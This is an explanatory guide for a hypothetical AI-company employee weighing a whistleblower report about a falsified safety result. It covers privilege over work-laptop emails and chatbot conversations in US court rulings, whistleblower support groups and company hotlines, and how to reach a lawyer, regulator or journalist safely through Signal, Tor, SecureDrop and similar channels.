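The privilege belongs to Mara, so her lawyer can't give it up against her wishes, but she can do so by accident. If she posts online that her lawyer confirmed the company broke the law, the company may argue that she waived privilege over that advice and perhaps over related conversations.

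### Writing to a lawyer from a work account or laptop

Many American courts use a test from *In Re Asia Global Crossing, Ltd* (Bernstein, 2005). Executives of a bankrupt telecoms company had emailed their personal lawyers through its mail system, and the trustee in charge of the company wanted to read the emails. Bernstein, a bankruptcy judge in New York, ruled that privilege depended on whether the executives could reasonably have expected confidentiality, and that using the company's system did not by itself destroy it.

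eDiscovery Law, a blog on electronic evidence, lists the four factors that courts took from the case:

- whether the company bans personal use of its systems
- whether it monitors the employee's computer or email
- whether third parties have a right of access to them
- whether the company told the employee about its policies, or the employee knew of them anyway

In Bernstein's case the evidence about the company's policies was unclear, so the executives kept their privilege. But a surgeon suing Beth Israel, a New York hospital, lost privilege because its policy gave him no right to privacy in his work email, despite the confidentiality notice at the end of his lawyers' messages. In 2020, a New York judge applied the same factors in a suit by Tinder co-founder Sean Rad and others against the dating app's parent company, and held that emails the employees sent on their employers' computers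 weren't privileged. Commercial Division Blog's *Employees' E-mails With Counsel Sent on Employer's Computer System Not Privileged* (2020) reports the ruling.

An employee can still win under this test if the employer has been lax. eDiscovery Law's *United States v. Nagle* (2010) describes a memorandum on a work laptop that stayed privileged even though the company had warned staff that email and internet use weren't private. The company didn't ban personal use, nobody could show that it had monitored the laptops, and nobody testified that the employee knew about the policy. A frontier AI company that makes staff accept a monitoring policy and runs software to enforce it would have a much stronger argument against privilege.

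Two state rulings show how much the choice of email account can matter. In the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency, Inc.* (2010), Marina Stengart had written to her lawyer from her personal web-based email account, but on her employer's laptop. Hunton's *New Jersey Supreme Court's Ruling Advances Employee Privacy* explains that the laptop had saved images of the web pages she visited, including her emails. The company retrieved them after she left and sued. The court ruled unanimously that the emails were still privileged and that the company's lawyers had broken an ethics rule by reading them and not telling her. Gordon, Savage and Sanlate's *New Jersey Supreme Court Rules that E-Mails Exchanged Between Employee and Her* notes that the court went further than the facts required and addressed even a policy banning all personal use.

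California's leading case reached the opposite result. Gina Holmes, an executive assistant, used her work computer to email a lawyer about suing her boss. She had signed a handbook that banned personal email, allowed the company to inspect any message at any time and compared email to a postcard. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Dev. Co*, Scotland (2011) held that the emails weren't privileged, comparing them to consulting a lawyer loudly in the boss's conference room with the door open. eDiscovery Law's *Employee's Use of a Work Computer to Communicate with Attorney* (2011) reports that the court rejected Holmes's arguments that she had a password and that the company didn't actually audit its computers. The court distinguished *Stengart* because Stengart had used a personal account that her employer's policies didn't cover.

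Mara works in California, so *Holmes* is the case to worry about. She might have an argument if she used her private Gmail account on the work laptop, but a court might not accept it. Even if a judge barred the company from using the messages in court, her manager might already have read them. She should use her own phone or computer, with no work account on it, and avoid the office network.

### Notes that a lawyer asks for

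A lawyer will often ask a new client to write down what happened. Attorney-client privilege may cover that account if the client writes it for the lawyer, uses it to get legal advice and keeps it confidential. The work-product doctrine separately protects material that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. This protection is weaker than privilege, since a court can order disclosure of some work product if the other side has a substantial need for it and can't reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere.

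Neither rule covers everything a client hands over. A diary that Mara kept for her own purposes wouldn't become privileged just because she gave it to her lawyer. She may not want it to be privileged anyway, because to show a court that she recorded her manager's threat on the day he made it, she would have to let the company see that record.

Keeping two documents makes sense. One is a plain, dated record of events that Mara would be willing to show a judge. The other contains her questions, doubts and guesses about the case, which she addresses to her lawyer and shows to nobody else. If she mixes the two, she may have to either forgo using the record as evidence or disclose her worries about its weak points. Her lawyer should tell her what to put in each before she starts.

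### Why Heppner's chatbot conversations were not privileged

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a subpoena and knew he was the target of an investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to write reports on his possible defences. FBI agents arrested him in November and seized from his home about 31 documents recording these conversations. His lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because he had put in information from counsel, had written the documents in order to talk to counsel, and had later given counsel the results.

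Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled against him in February 2026. Claude isn't a lawyer, and a discussion of legal issues between two non-lawyers isn't privileged. The conversations also weren't confidential, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and might disclose data to third parties, including government regulators, or in connection with litigation.

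Rakoff found the purpose of the conversations harder to decide. Heppner had meant to talk to his lawyers, but they hadn't asked him to use Claude. Rakoff therefore asked whether Heppner was seeking legal advice from Claude itself, and noted that Claude tells users it can't provide any. Heppner could not make the documents privileged by giving them to his lawyers afterwards.

Heppner also waived privilege over any legal advice from his lawyers that he had typed in. This may be the most important part of the ruling for whistleblowers, because a worker who pastes a lawyer's privileged letter into a chatbot and asks for a simpler explanation could lose privilege over the letter.

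Rakoff also rejected the work-product argument. He held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had not requested the documents or put their strategy into them. The lawyers conceded that the documents affected their strategy later but did not reflect it when Heppner wrote them.

Rakoff suggested that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like an accountant or other trained professional whose work helping a lawyer can be privileged, but he didn't decide the point. A client who wants to rely on this argument should at least have the lawyer's instruction in writing and use a service whose terms the lawyer has checked.

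### Later rulings on chatbots

Other judges have been more willing to protect these conversations, but as work product rather than under attorney-client privilege. On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself in an employment case, hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. According to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), the judge reasoned that a person waives work-product protection by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands, and that ChatGPT is a tool rather than a person.

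Archie Morgan's case is the most like Mara's. He says his employer fired him partly for whistleblowing, and he too had no lawyer. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) held that the federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer, and cited earlier rulings that protected litigants' diaries and notebooks. She pointed out that Gmail users keep some claim to privacy even though Google can access their messages. But she made Morgan name the AI tool he had used with the company's confidential information, and barred him from putting more of it into mainstream chatbots.

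In June, a Texas judge extended the protection to a party who did have a lawyer. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that he first reviewed the ChatGPT conversations privately. The day after that ruling, in *Assini v Hayward*, Fischer (2026) blocked a subpoena sent directly to OpenAI for a self-represented man's prompts, uploads and answers. She found Dominguez Braswell's reasoning more persuasive than Rakoff's.

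In *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) call *Heppner* the lone outlier and say that the civil courts have confined it to its facts. Roth and Wexler argue that *Heppner* was wrong because the work-product doctrine was never limited to what lawyers create, and privilege has never depended on whether the lawyer or the client initiated an exchange.

The critics have the better argument on work product in federal civil cases, but Mara shouldn't rely on it, because these are trial-court rulings and none binds a judge in California. The Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", whereas California's statute covers an attorney's work product, so a Californian with a lawyer may have less protection for her own chats. Work-product protection also applies only if she was expecting litigation. If she asked a chatbot in October whether a wrong number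 in a safety report was serious, she may not have been expecting any. According to Lee and colleagues, even the Texas judge ordered pages that weren't work product to be disclosed.

Halgand-Mishra (2026), who heads the whistleblower support organisation The Signals Network, tells whistleblowers to keep anything sensitive out of chatbots. In *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots*, she says several people had recently come to her organisation on ChatGPT's recommendation, and she worries about how much they had told it first. She also cites a court order that made OpenAI produce user logs in a copyright case. That order is weaker evidence than it sounds because, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, it covered twenty million consumer chats but excluded deleted, temporary and Enterprise ones, and OpenAI removed identifying information first. Still, if Mara had described her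 team and the 31 trials, a reader at her company could identify her without her name.

### Asking the employer's own chatbot

In most of these rulings, the courts assumed that the company storing the conversation was uninvolved in the dispute, but for someone who works at an AI company, that company may be the opposing party.

Suppose Mara asks the company's internal assistant, on her work laptop, whether she should report the false figure. She is using a work system under a work policy, which is close to what Holmes did, except that Holmes was writing to a lawyer. Employers also have a reason to monitor these chats, because doing so may help protect the company's own privilege and confidential information. Ogletree, a law firm that represents employers, suggested after the Texas ruling that they may want to monitor how staff use AI for this purpose.

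Suppose Mara uses a personal account on her own phone to talk to the chatbot her employer sells to the public. Her prompts still go to her employer's servers, even if she thinks of them as private. The judges in Michigan and Colorado protected the chats because the users hadn't given them to an adversary or made it likely that one would get them. The company's lawyers could argue that Mara gave hers directly to the company she is now suing. None of the rulings above deals with this situation.

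The company's internal rules may forbid its security team from searching customers' accounts, and nothing suggests that AI companies routinely search them to find whistleblowers. But according to AIWI, in February 2026 OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. It had access to internal Slack messages, email and documents, and the team used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the press.

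If Mara used a rival's chatbot, the conversation would stay off her employer's servers, but she would still face the same problem as Heppner. She can safely read about whistleblower law in general on her own device, but for anything that involves the facts of her case, she needs a person who owes her confidentiality.

### What each kind of helper can promise

| Helper | What they can usually promise | Main limit |
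|---|---|---|
| Private lawyer | Privileged advice and a professional duty of confidentiality | May cost a lot, and the client can lose the privilege |
| Legal nonprofit | The same, once one of its lawyers is advising the worker | May refer the worker elsewhere after reading the first enquiry |
| Support organisation | Discretion, practical help and introductions | Usually no privilege, so a court may order it to hand over messages |
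| Journalist | Not to name the source | Gives no legal advice and wants to publish |
| Regulator | Confidentiality under its own rules, and sometimes power to demand records | Acts for the public, not the worker, and may have to disclose evidence in a case |
| Company hotline | Possibly anonymity | The company receives the report |

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality is broader than privilege because it forbids the lawyer from volunteering a client's statements to anyone, not just in court. Exceptions vary by state and often allow disclosure to prevent someone's death. Since Mara's concern involves biological weapons, she should ask about this exception at the start.

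Reporters often have some legal protection against being forced to name a source. California's constitution stops courts from holding a journalist in contempt for refusing to do so, but protection in federal court is less certain. A journalist's promise of confidentiality covers only what the journalist does, so the company may still identify the whistleblower from the published details.

Unlike the others, a regulator may have the power to make the company produce the original record. The SEC accepts anonymous tips, which is useful if the false figure might mislead investors. In Europe, a worker can report breaches of the AI Act through the secure tool that the EU launched in November 2025.

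The Employment Rights Act 1996 also protects disclosures British workers make while getting legal advice, without the tests that apply to disclosures to outsiders. English litigation privilege covers documents a client creates mainly for litigation that is in reasonable prospect, even if no lawyer told the client to create them. Heppner might therefore have had a better argument under English law, though he would still have had to show that the documents were confidential.

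### Organisations that support whistleblowers

AIWI is the organisation most focused on AI companies. It began in Berlin in 2025 and combines research and campaigning with support for individual insiders. Its Contact Hub lists lawyers who take whistleblower cases for free, so Mara could use it to find a lawyer without telling AIWI anything about her case.

Halgand-Mishra says The Signals Network has supported hundreds of whistleblowers and journalists' sources. The number it supported almost doubled in 2025, while the number who contacted it rose by 268%. Demand is growing much faster than the help available, so a worker may have to wait for a reply. Encode says the organisation is particularly good at helping people who choose to speak to the press.

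Psst runs a digital safe where workers can deposit information. It can match reports from people at the same employer, which helps when several people each hold part of the evidence or nobody wants to be first. This would suit staff in different offices of a large company who had noticed the same practice. It may not suit Mara, because only six people saw the raw result. A second report might never come, and the company's logs may expire while she waits. Before depositing anything, she should ask who can read it, whether a lawyer reviews it for the purpose of advising her, and what would happen if a court demanded the information.

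Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is a nonprofit whose lawyers work on the dangers of AI and other new technologies. Their knowledge of the subject could save Mara hours of explaining what a capability test is. But they don't necessarily represent her, so she should ask whether the organisation would take her on as a client or refer her to someone else.

Two older American groups have far more experience with whistleblowing in general. The Government Accountability Project, founded in 1977, has directly represented more than 8,000 whistleblowers, and the National Whistleblower Center connects people with private lawyers free of charge. These descriptions come from Encode's guide, which experts in whistleblower law checked in July 2025. Services change, so a worker should confirm what a group currently offers before relying on it.

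### Subpoenas to nonprofits

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and the recipient doesn't have to be a party to the lawsuit. If Mara describes her concerns to a campaigner who is neither a lawyer nor working for one, the messages are usually not privileged. A sympathetic organisation can object that the demand is too broad or would interfere with its political work, but a judge may not agree.

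In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. One was Encode, which published the whistleblower guide. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy served him at home and that OpenAI asked for his private messages with former OpenAI employees and others. He objected and did not provide them. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics.

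AIWI describes the subpoenas as part of a pattern of deterring disclosure. OpenAI's stated reason may have been sincere, since Musk did have an interest in opposing the company, but that would matter little to a former employee whose messages ended up with its lawyers. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that AIWI itself received a cease-and-desist letter from an AI company it wouldn't name, over a campaign asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

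Mara can ask a support group for the names of three lawyers, or for help with the stress, without mentioning the 31 trials, so the group has no information about them to hand over. If the group needs more detail, her lawyer can decide whether to involve the group in the legal work, which may extend privilege to some of the conversations. She should also ask how long the group keeps messages. Routine deletion is legitimate, but once a group expects a subpoena, deleting relevant messages can be a serious offence.

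### What the companies' own hotlines offer

In October 2024, after the row over its departure agreements, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer criticised the policy in December 2025 for giving few specific protections and for running its reporting channels through the company's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint became a lawsuit. The Information later reported that Anthropic had taken similar steps and that OpenAI had then updated its policy.

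Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to give covered employees a way to report catastrophic dangers anonymously, even if company policies suggest this is optional. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any whom a report accuses. Mara can therefore expect senior people to read a report about the 31 trials.

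Anthropic already had a narrower channel under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it promises to take as its models improve. An October 2024 revision let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to a designated officer, and promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. In principle, the officer is better suited than a legal department to receive a safety complaint, but an officer who approved a release may find it hard to judge fairly whether it broke the policy.

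| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First published a whistleblowing policy | October 2024 | After OpenAI, around the end of 2025 |
| Anonymous reports of catastrophic danger | Required by SB 53 | Required by SB 53, and promised earlier for breaches of its scaling policy |
| Who reads reports | The legal team, under the 2024 policy, plus officers and directors under SB 53 | The officer responsible for the scaling policy, for breaches of it, plus officers and directors under SB 53 |

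Both companies can change these arrangements, so an employee should read the current text to see which people or departments receive a report. If an outside firm runs the hotline, it may withhold the caller's phone number, but the company still learns what the caller reported. In Mara's case, that alone would narrow the possible callers to six people.

The company may also put its own lawyers in charge of the investigation, which lets it claim privilege over their interviews and conclusions. Mara might never see what they found. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wants companies to publish figures on how many reports they receive and what happens to them. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a hotline gets problems fixed. OpenAI had not agreed to publish them when Transformer asked about the policies.

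An internal report can still be sensible. It may be the quickest way to correct an honest mistake, and it gives Mara evidence that the company knew about the problem. But her lawyer should read it before she sends it.

### A first message to a lawyer

Before a law firm can take a case, it has to check whether it already represents the other side. An AI company may use a dozen firms, and others may represent its investors or suppliers. For this check, the firm needs the names of the people and companies involved, but not the evidence.

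Lawyers generally owe some confidentiality even to people they turn away. But many firms' websites warn that an unsolicited email creates no duty to the sender, and nobody wants to discover that they have just sent their evidence to the company's own lawyers. Mara could write this from her personal account, on her own device:

> I work for [company] in California and would like advice on whether and how to report a concern about my employer. Before I describe it, could you tell me whether your firm represents, or has represented, the company or [its largest investor], and whether you will treat this enquiry as confidential? My employer has not disciplined or dismissed me, and I don't know of any deadline. I have not attached any documents. Please reply only to this address.

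The message gives the firm enough to begin its conflict check and send the enquiry to the right person. It leaves out biological weapons, the safety report, both numbers and the size of her team. The subject line can be "Request for a consultation". The firm will need her full name and perhaps her manager's to finish the check, and she can give them by phone once it has confirmed that it doesn't represent the company.

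She should change the sentence about deadlines if it isn't true. Some American retaliation claims expire quickly. For example, a worker has 30 days to file a federal complaint over retaliation for raising workplace safety concerns, and 180 days under the main law protecting people who report securities fraud. If the company has suspended her or sent her legal papers, her first message should include the date.

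Mara could easily write a worse version late at night, explaining that she is one of six people who saw the real result, saying that the company changed 31 to 13, and attaching the table to prove it. If the firm turned out to represent her employer, she would have identified herself, disclosed confidential information and created a record of both.

Once the firm has cleared the check, Mara can ask who will read her messages, what the work will cost and whether the lawyer has handled whistleblower cases before. She should also ask whether the firm uses automatic note-takers or AI tools on client conversations, and which company makes them, because the lawyer might otherwise use her employer's chatbot to summarise their meetings.

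## Choosing a channel and setting it up

A channel can expose a report's contents, the fact that two people were in touch, the network that carried the message, and whatever stays on each device afterwards. The table compares nine channels on these four points. It assumes Mara uses her own devices, because on a work laptop her employer may be able to see all four, whichever channel she picks.

| Channel | Who can read or hear it | Who can see the contact | What the network shows | What stays behind |
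|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | The speakers, and police with a wiretap order | The phone company, which logs both numbers, the time and the length | The phone's rough location | Call lists on both phones |
| Ordinary email | Both email providers | Both email providers | A connection to the sender's provider | Copies in both mailboxes |
| Encrypted email | Sender and recipient, if both ends support it | Both email providers | A connection to the sender's provider | Copies in both mailboxes |
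| Signal | Sender and recipient | The recipient | A connection to Signal, but not the recipient's name | Messages, notifications and backups on both sides |
| Web form | The organisation and any contractor running the form | The organisation, if the form asks for a name or logs internet addresses | The website's name | Browser history |
| Anonymous two-way mailbox | The organisation and any contractor running it | The organisation sees that someone wrote, but not who | The website's name, unless the reporter uses Tor | Browser history and a receipt code |
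| SecureDrop over Tor | The newsroom | The newsroom sees that someone wrote, but not who | Use of Tor, but not the destination | A codename and any copies of files |
| Post | Anyone who opens the envelope | The postal service, from the outside of the envelope | A postmark | The letter itself |
| Meeting in person | Anyone in earshot, and any device that is recording | Witnesses, cameras and calendars | The location of any phones | Notes |

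An ordinary call to a lawyer from Mara's own phone protects her better than an encrypted message typed on her work laptop, because her employer can't get her phone company's records without legal process. A letter without a return address avoids computers, but the recipient can't write back to ask what she meant.

### Registering on Signal

Signal is a free app for end-to-end encrypted messages and calls. It comes from an American nonprofit that has no connection with The Signals Network. New users normally register with a phone number. The app no longer shows that number to everyone by default, but Signal notes that people who already have it saved will still see it.

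Mara can create a username and give her lawyer that instead of her number. The username is only for starting a conversation, and the lawyer has to type it exactly, including the digits at the end. The chat shows a separate profile name, which she also chooses. In the privacy settings, she can stop people from finding her by number. This makes it harder for a colleague who knows her number to tell whether she has an account, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American group that trains journalists in digital security.

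In September 2026, Signal was testing a $3 option on Android to register without a phone number, with an iPhone version still some way off (Rudra, 2026, *Signal Will Let You Sign Up Without a Phone Number*). Users receive two credentials instead, and losing either one means losing the account permanently (Guyot, 2026, *Signal teste enfin les comptes sans numéro de téléphone*). Before the test began, Privacy Guides' *Signal is Looking at Adding an Option to Sign Up* (2026) noted that payment details can identify someone as easily as a phone number. A worker writing to her own lawyer gains little from this option, since the lawyer will know her name anyway.

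### Safety numbers

When Mara writes to her lawyer, her app gets the lawyer's public key from Signal's directory and uses it to encrypt the message. If an intruder replaced the key in the directory with their own, the app would encrypt the message to the intruder, and nothing would look wrong. Mara and her lawyer can check for this by comparing their safety number, a long number that depends on both people's keys. If both phones show the same number, nobody has swapped a key. They can compare it by scanning a code when they meet or by reading the number out over the phone.

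Almost nobody compared safety numbers, according to The Next Web's article *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are*. In August 2026 Signal added an automatic check, described in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026). Signal keeps a permanent log of every change to its directory. Each user's app regularly checks its own entry, and two outside companies check that everyone is seeing the same log. But the check works only if Mara has the lawyer's phone number, so if they connected by username, they still need to compare safety numbers.

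Neither method proves who is holding the phone. Mara can check this by calling the law firm's listed number and comparing safety numbers with the lawyer during the call.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published computer-checked proofs about the security of Signal's code for one-to-one chats. The proofs cover an attacker who controls the network and Signal's servers. anoni.net's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026) lists what they leave out, including group chats, people who use more than one device, and the initial check of the other person's identity. Recent attacks have exploited the last two of these gaps without breaking the encryption.

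### Linked devices and stolen accounts

Signal users can link other devices to their account, and each one then receives their messages. For years these were mainly computers and iPads, but in August 2026 Signal began extending the feature to additional phones and Android tablets, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. If Mara has linked her work laptop, her employer's software may be able to capture her chats there. She can see every linked device in the app's settings and remove any of them.

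Spies have used the same feature. *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), a warning from the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, describes two methods. In one, the attacker poses as a contact and sends a link or QR code that adds the attacker's device to the victim's account. In the other, a fake support account asks for the victim's verification code and PIN, then takes over the account. The agencies said the campaign had got into thousands of accounts, including those of officials and journalists. *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the attackers had written to almost 14,000 accounts by January 2026.

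By June the fake support accounts were also asking for the recovery key to the victim's backups, which would let them read old messages. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) warns that a stolen key keeps working even if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number. The victim has to generate a new key in the settings, but this won't protect a backup the attacker has already downloaded.

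Mara is an unlikely target for Russian intelligence, but a journalist she writes to might be a likely one, and anyone who got into the journalist's account could read her messages. She can't secure that account, so she should leave out anything the journalist doesn't need. To protect her own account, she can turn on Registration Lock, which stops anyone from re-registering her number without her PIN. She should also ignore any message from "Signal Support", because anyone can choose that profile name, and Signal says it never contacts users in the app and has no support bots. Signal now tells users in the app that profile names are unverified, according to Help Net Security's *Signal responds to phishing attacks with new in-app security warnings*.

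### Notifications, backups and AI assistants

Encryption doesn't protect the copies a phone makes of a message after decrypting it. 404 Media's *FBI Extracts Suspect’s Deleted Signal Messages Saved in iPhone Notification Database* reports that the FBI recovered incoming messages from a defendant's iPhone even though the Signal app was no longer on it, because the phone had saved the text of the notifications. Apple fixed the fault on 22 April 2026, according to its *About the security content of iOS 26.4.2 and iPadOS 26.4.2* (2026), and 404 Media says the update also removed notifications that phones had already saved.

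The FBI had the phone and special software, which Mara's employer is unlikely to have. A colleague glancing at her locked phone on a desk is a much more common risk. She can reduce both risks by installing updates and setting Signal's notifications to hide the sender's name and the message.

Signal's backups are optional. The app encrypts each one with a 64-character recovery key that Signal never receives, so nobody can open the backup without the key. Mara could keep hers in a password manager she doesn't use for work. As the news site Aftermath points out, her lawyer can back up their conversation even if she doesn't.

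AI assistants can make another copy of a chat by taking screenshots. In November 2026 Signal changed its iPhone and Android apps to stop assistants such as Gemini and Siri from doing this. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that the block is on by default. *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (SC Media, 2026) adds that users can switch it off and that Signal's defences are weaker on Macs. This matters particularly to people in Mara's position, because their employers make AI assistants. If Mara has let her employer's assistant read the screen of her personal Mac, it might upload her chats with her lawyer to her employer's servers.

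### What Signal has handed over

The best evidence of what data Signal holds about its users is what it has produced when legally compelled, because a company can't lawfully withhold records that a valid order covers. Signal's *Government Requests* lists eight sets of demands that the company has published since 2016. In response to the first, Signal could provide only the date and time a user registered and the last day the user connected.

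Ten years later, Signal could still provide little more data. In March 2026, Signal (2026) published a grand jury subpoena for information on 37 phone numbers. Seven had no account, and Signal had no data on another 24 for the period in question. It provided account creation and connection times for the remaining six. Another subpoena, in October, covered four numbers, only one of which had an account.

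Signal gave the investigators no messages, contacts or groups, because it didn't have them. If Mara and her employer ended up in court, the company's lawyers would have far more success demanding the messages from her than from Signal.

### Encrypted email

Services such as Proton Mail and Tuta encrypt messages end to end between their own users. But if Mara writes from Proton to a lawyer who uses Gmail, Google can normally read the message. She can avoid this by sending a message that opens only with a password, which she gives the lawyer by phone. She and the lawyer could also use PGP, an older encryption system that works with most email services. The email services can still see who wrote to whom, and Proton doesn't encrypt subject lines end to end.

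Encrypted email doesn't make the sender anonymous. In 2021 Proton complied with a Swiss legal order to record a French climate activist's internet address, and police used the address to identify the activist. AIWI recommends signing up through Tor when anonymity matters. It also advises keeping a sensitive account in a separate app to avoid sending a message from the wrong address.

Encrypted email suits long messages and attachments to a known recipient. Cloud storage needs care because the provider holds the files. Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal research in 2021, photographed documents and uploaded them to Google Drive to share with a reporter. In GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, the Harvard technologist Latanya Sweeney says this took a lot of trust in Google. A Google employee who did the same would be storing the evidence with their own employer.

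### How Tor separates sender and destination

Tor is a free network that passes internet traffic through three relays, which are computers run by volunteers around the world. Tor Browser wraps each request in three layers of encryption so that no single relay has both Mara's internet address and the address of the website she wants. The first relay has Mara's address and removes one layer to reveal the second relay's, but not the website's. The second has only the addresses of the relays on either side of it. The third removes the last layer and contacts the website, but doesn't have Mara's address.

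Some services, including SecureDrop, have an onion address, which works only inside Tor. Traffic to these addresses never leaves the Tor network, so no final relay can see which website someone is visiting.

Mara's internet provider can still see when she uses Tor and roughly how much data she sends. An observer who could watch both her connection and the website's might match the two by timing. This takes resources an employer is unlikely to have, but an employer can easily watch its own network. In December 2013, Harvard student Eldo Kim emailed bomb threats through Tor to get out of an exam. He used the university's wireless network, and the university had a record of who had recently connected to Tor through it. FBI agents questioned him and he confessed.

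So Mara shouldn't use Tor at the office. At home it is usually enough, since her employer can't see her provider's records. Tor also can't hide her identity from a service she logs in to, such as her personal email. AIWI warns that documents downloaded through Tor may contact other computers when she opens them, and recommends opening them on an offline device.

### Two-way mailboxes

A simple web form gives an anonymous reporter one chance to explain the problem. If Mara writes that her company falsified a safety result, the regulator may need to know which result and where the original is, and it might close the case if it can't ask her.

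GlobaLeaks, free Italian software that public bodies and newsrooms use, gives a 16-digit receipt to each person who files a report. Mara can return to the site and enter hers to read the recipient's questions, answer them and add files without giving an email address or a name. Barcelona's city council has run an anonymous mailbox on GlobaLeaks since 2017 and suggests using Tor to reach it.

The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has a reporting tool that works on the same principle. The European Commission says the tool accepts reports in any official EU language and lets whistleblowers receive updates and answer questions anonymously. If Mara's company sells its model in Europe, she could use the tool from California, though her lawyer should first check whether any law would protect her.

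The receipt works like a password, and normally nobody can replace it. It may also be Mara's only proof that she wrote the report, which she might need in a retaliation claim. She could give her lawyer copies of the receipt and what she submitted, since the mailbox may delete old reports.

### SecureDrop

The Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains SecureDrop, a system that lets sources send messages and files to newsrooms and receive replies. The source opens the newsroom's onion address in Tor Browser, and the site generates a codename of several random words, which the source uses to return for replies. The software keeps no record of the source's internet address. In the standard setup, journalists open the files on a computer that never connects to the internet, so a malicious file can't send anything out.

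These precautions make SecureDrop slow. A journalist may check it only every few days, and a source who forgets the codename has to start again. SecureDrop also reaches only the press, so it best suits someone who has already decided, with legal advice, to go to a journalist and stay anonymous.

### Cover traffic in the Guardian's app

Tor hides where a message is going but not the fact that someone is using Tor. CoverDrop, a system from researchers at the University of Cambridge, hides the fact that anyone is sending a message. The Guardian has used it in its news app since June 2025.

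Every phone with the app regularly sends the Guardian a small encrypted packet, whether or not its owner has written a message. Almost all the packets are dummies. When a source writes to a journalist, her message replaces the next dummy and is sent at the same size and time. If a million phones each sent one packet an hour, someone watching the network would see a million packets an hour whether or not Mara had written. A secure server at the newspaper discards the dummies and passes on the real messages. Replies go to every phone in one encrypted bundle, and only the source's phone can open the reply meant for her.

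The app also stores an encrypted file of the same kind on every phone, so an inspection shouldn't reveal whether the owner has ever used the feature. The source needs a passphrase to open the messages, which disappear after two weeks. The system is for short texts because its packets are small and infrequent. A source can make first contact through it and then agree with the journalist on another way to send documents.

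Someone monitoring Mara's network would see only that she reads the Guardian, though she still shouldn't use the app for this purpose on a company phone. The system connects her only with the Guardian's journalists, so she would need another channel to reach a lawyer or regulator.

### Checking that an address is genuine

None of these channels helps if Mara sends her report to an impostor. The padlock in a browser shows that the connection to a website is encrypted, but not who owns the website. A fake website can easily have a padlock too.

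To check that a channel is genuine, a whistleblower should start from a source that the person contacting her doesn't control. For a lawyer, she can look up the name in the state bar's public register, find the firm's number there and call it. For a regulator, she can type the address of its official website and follow the link to the reporting page. A public body may use a contractor's software, so a genuine form may have an unfamiliar address. For a newsroom, she can compare the onion address on its website with the one in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's SecureDrop directory. She should compare the whole address, because a forger can generate one with the same first few characters.

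Suppose a stranger messages her on Signal, says he is her lawyer's paralegal and asks her to send the table of results. He may know her lawyer's name and have the right photograph on his profile. The FBI and CISA advise checking an unexpected request through a different channel, so she should call the firm's main number, not one he gives her.

### Disappearing messages and the duty to keep evidence

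Signal can automatically delete the messages in a chat after a set time. This reduces what someone could find on a lost or stolen phone, though the recipient can still photograph the screen. The FBI and CISA recommend the feature for sensitive messages, but tell people with employer-issued devices to check first that the law and the employer's retention rules allow it.

Automatic deletion can cause legal trouble for people planning to sue. In American civil cases, workers as well as companies must keep relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a federal court finds that someone deleted messages to keep them from the other side, it can tell the jury to assume the messages were unfavourable to that person, or dismiss the case. In *FTC v. Noland*, executives accused of running a pyramid scheme moved to Signal and turned on automatic deletion soon after learning that the FTC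 was investigating them. In 2021 a federal judge in Arizona ruled that the FTC was entitled to an inference that the lost messages would have hurt the executives' case.

The judge looked at when and why the executives started deleting messages. A timer that Mara set on all her chats two years ago looks much less suspicious than one she turns on the day after her manager threatens her. Even so, she should turn the timer off for relevant chats once she starts thinking seriously about a claim. She may have to keep messages with her lawyer even if they are privileged, and the lawyer can tell her which ones.

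She may want to keep her chats anyway, because a message in which a colleague confirms the 31 could be among her best evidence. Tech Worker Handbook advises workers to learn how to export their chats. She can protect the ones she keeps by using a strong passcode and turning off notification previews.

### A confidential call with a lawyer

If Mara only wants legal advice, she doesn't need to be anonymous. GIJN reports that most of the people who had come to Psst, the service with the digital safe, wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. She needs to keep her employer from hearing the conversation or learning about it, and she can do this with the phone she already owns:

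1. She finds the lawyer's number in the state bar's register, on her own phone and off the office network.
2. She calls from home or on a walk, outside working hours, and leaves the appointment out of her work calendar.
3. She leaves her work laptop and work phone in another room, and doesn't use an AI note-taker.
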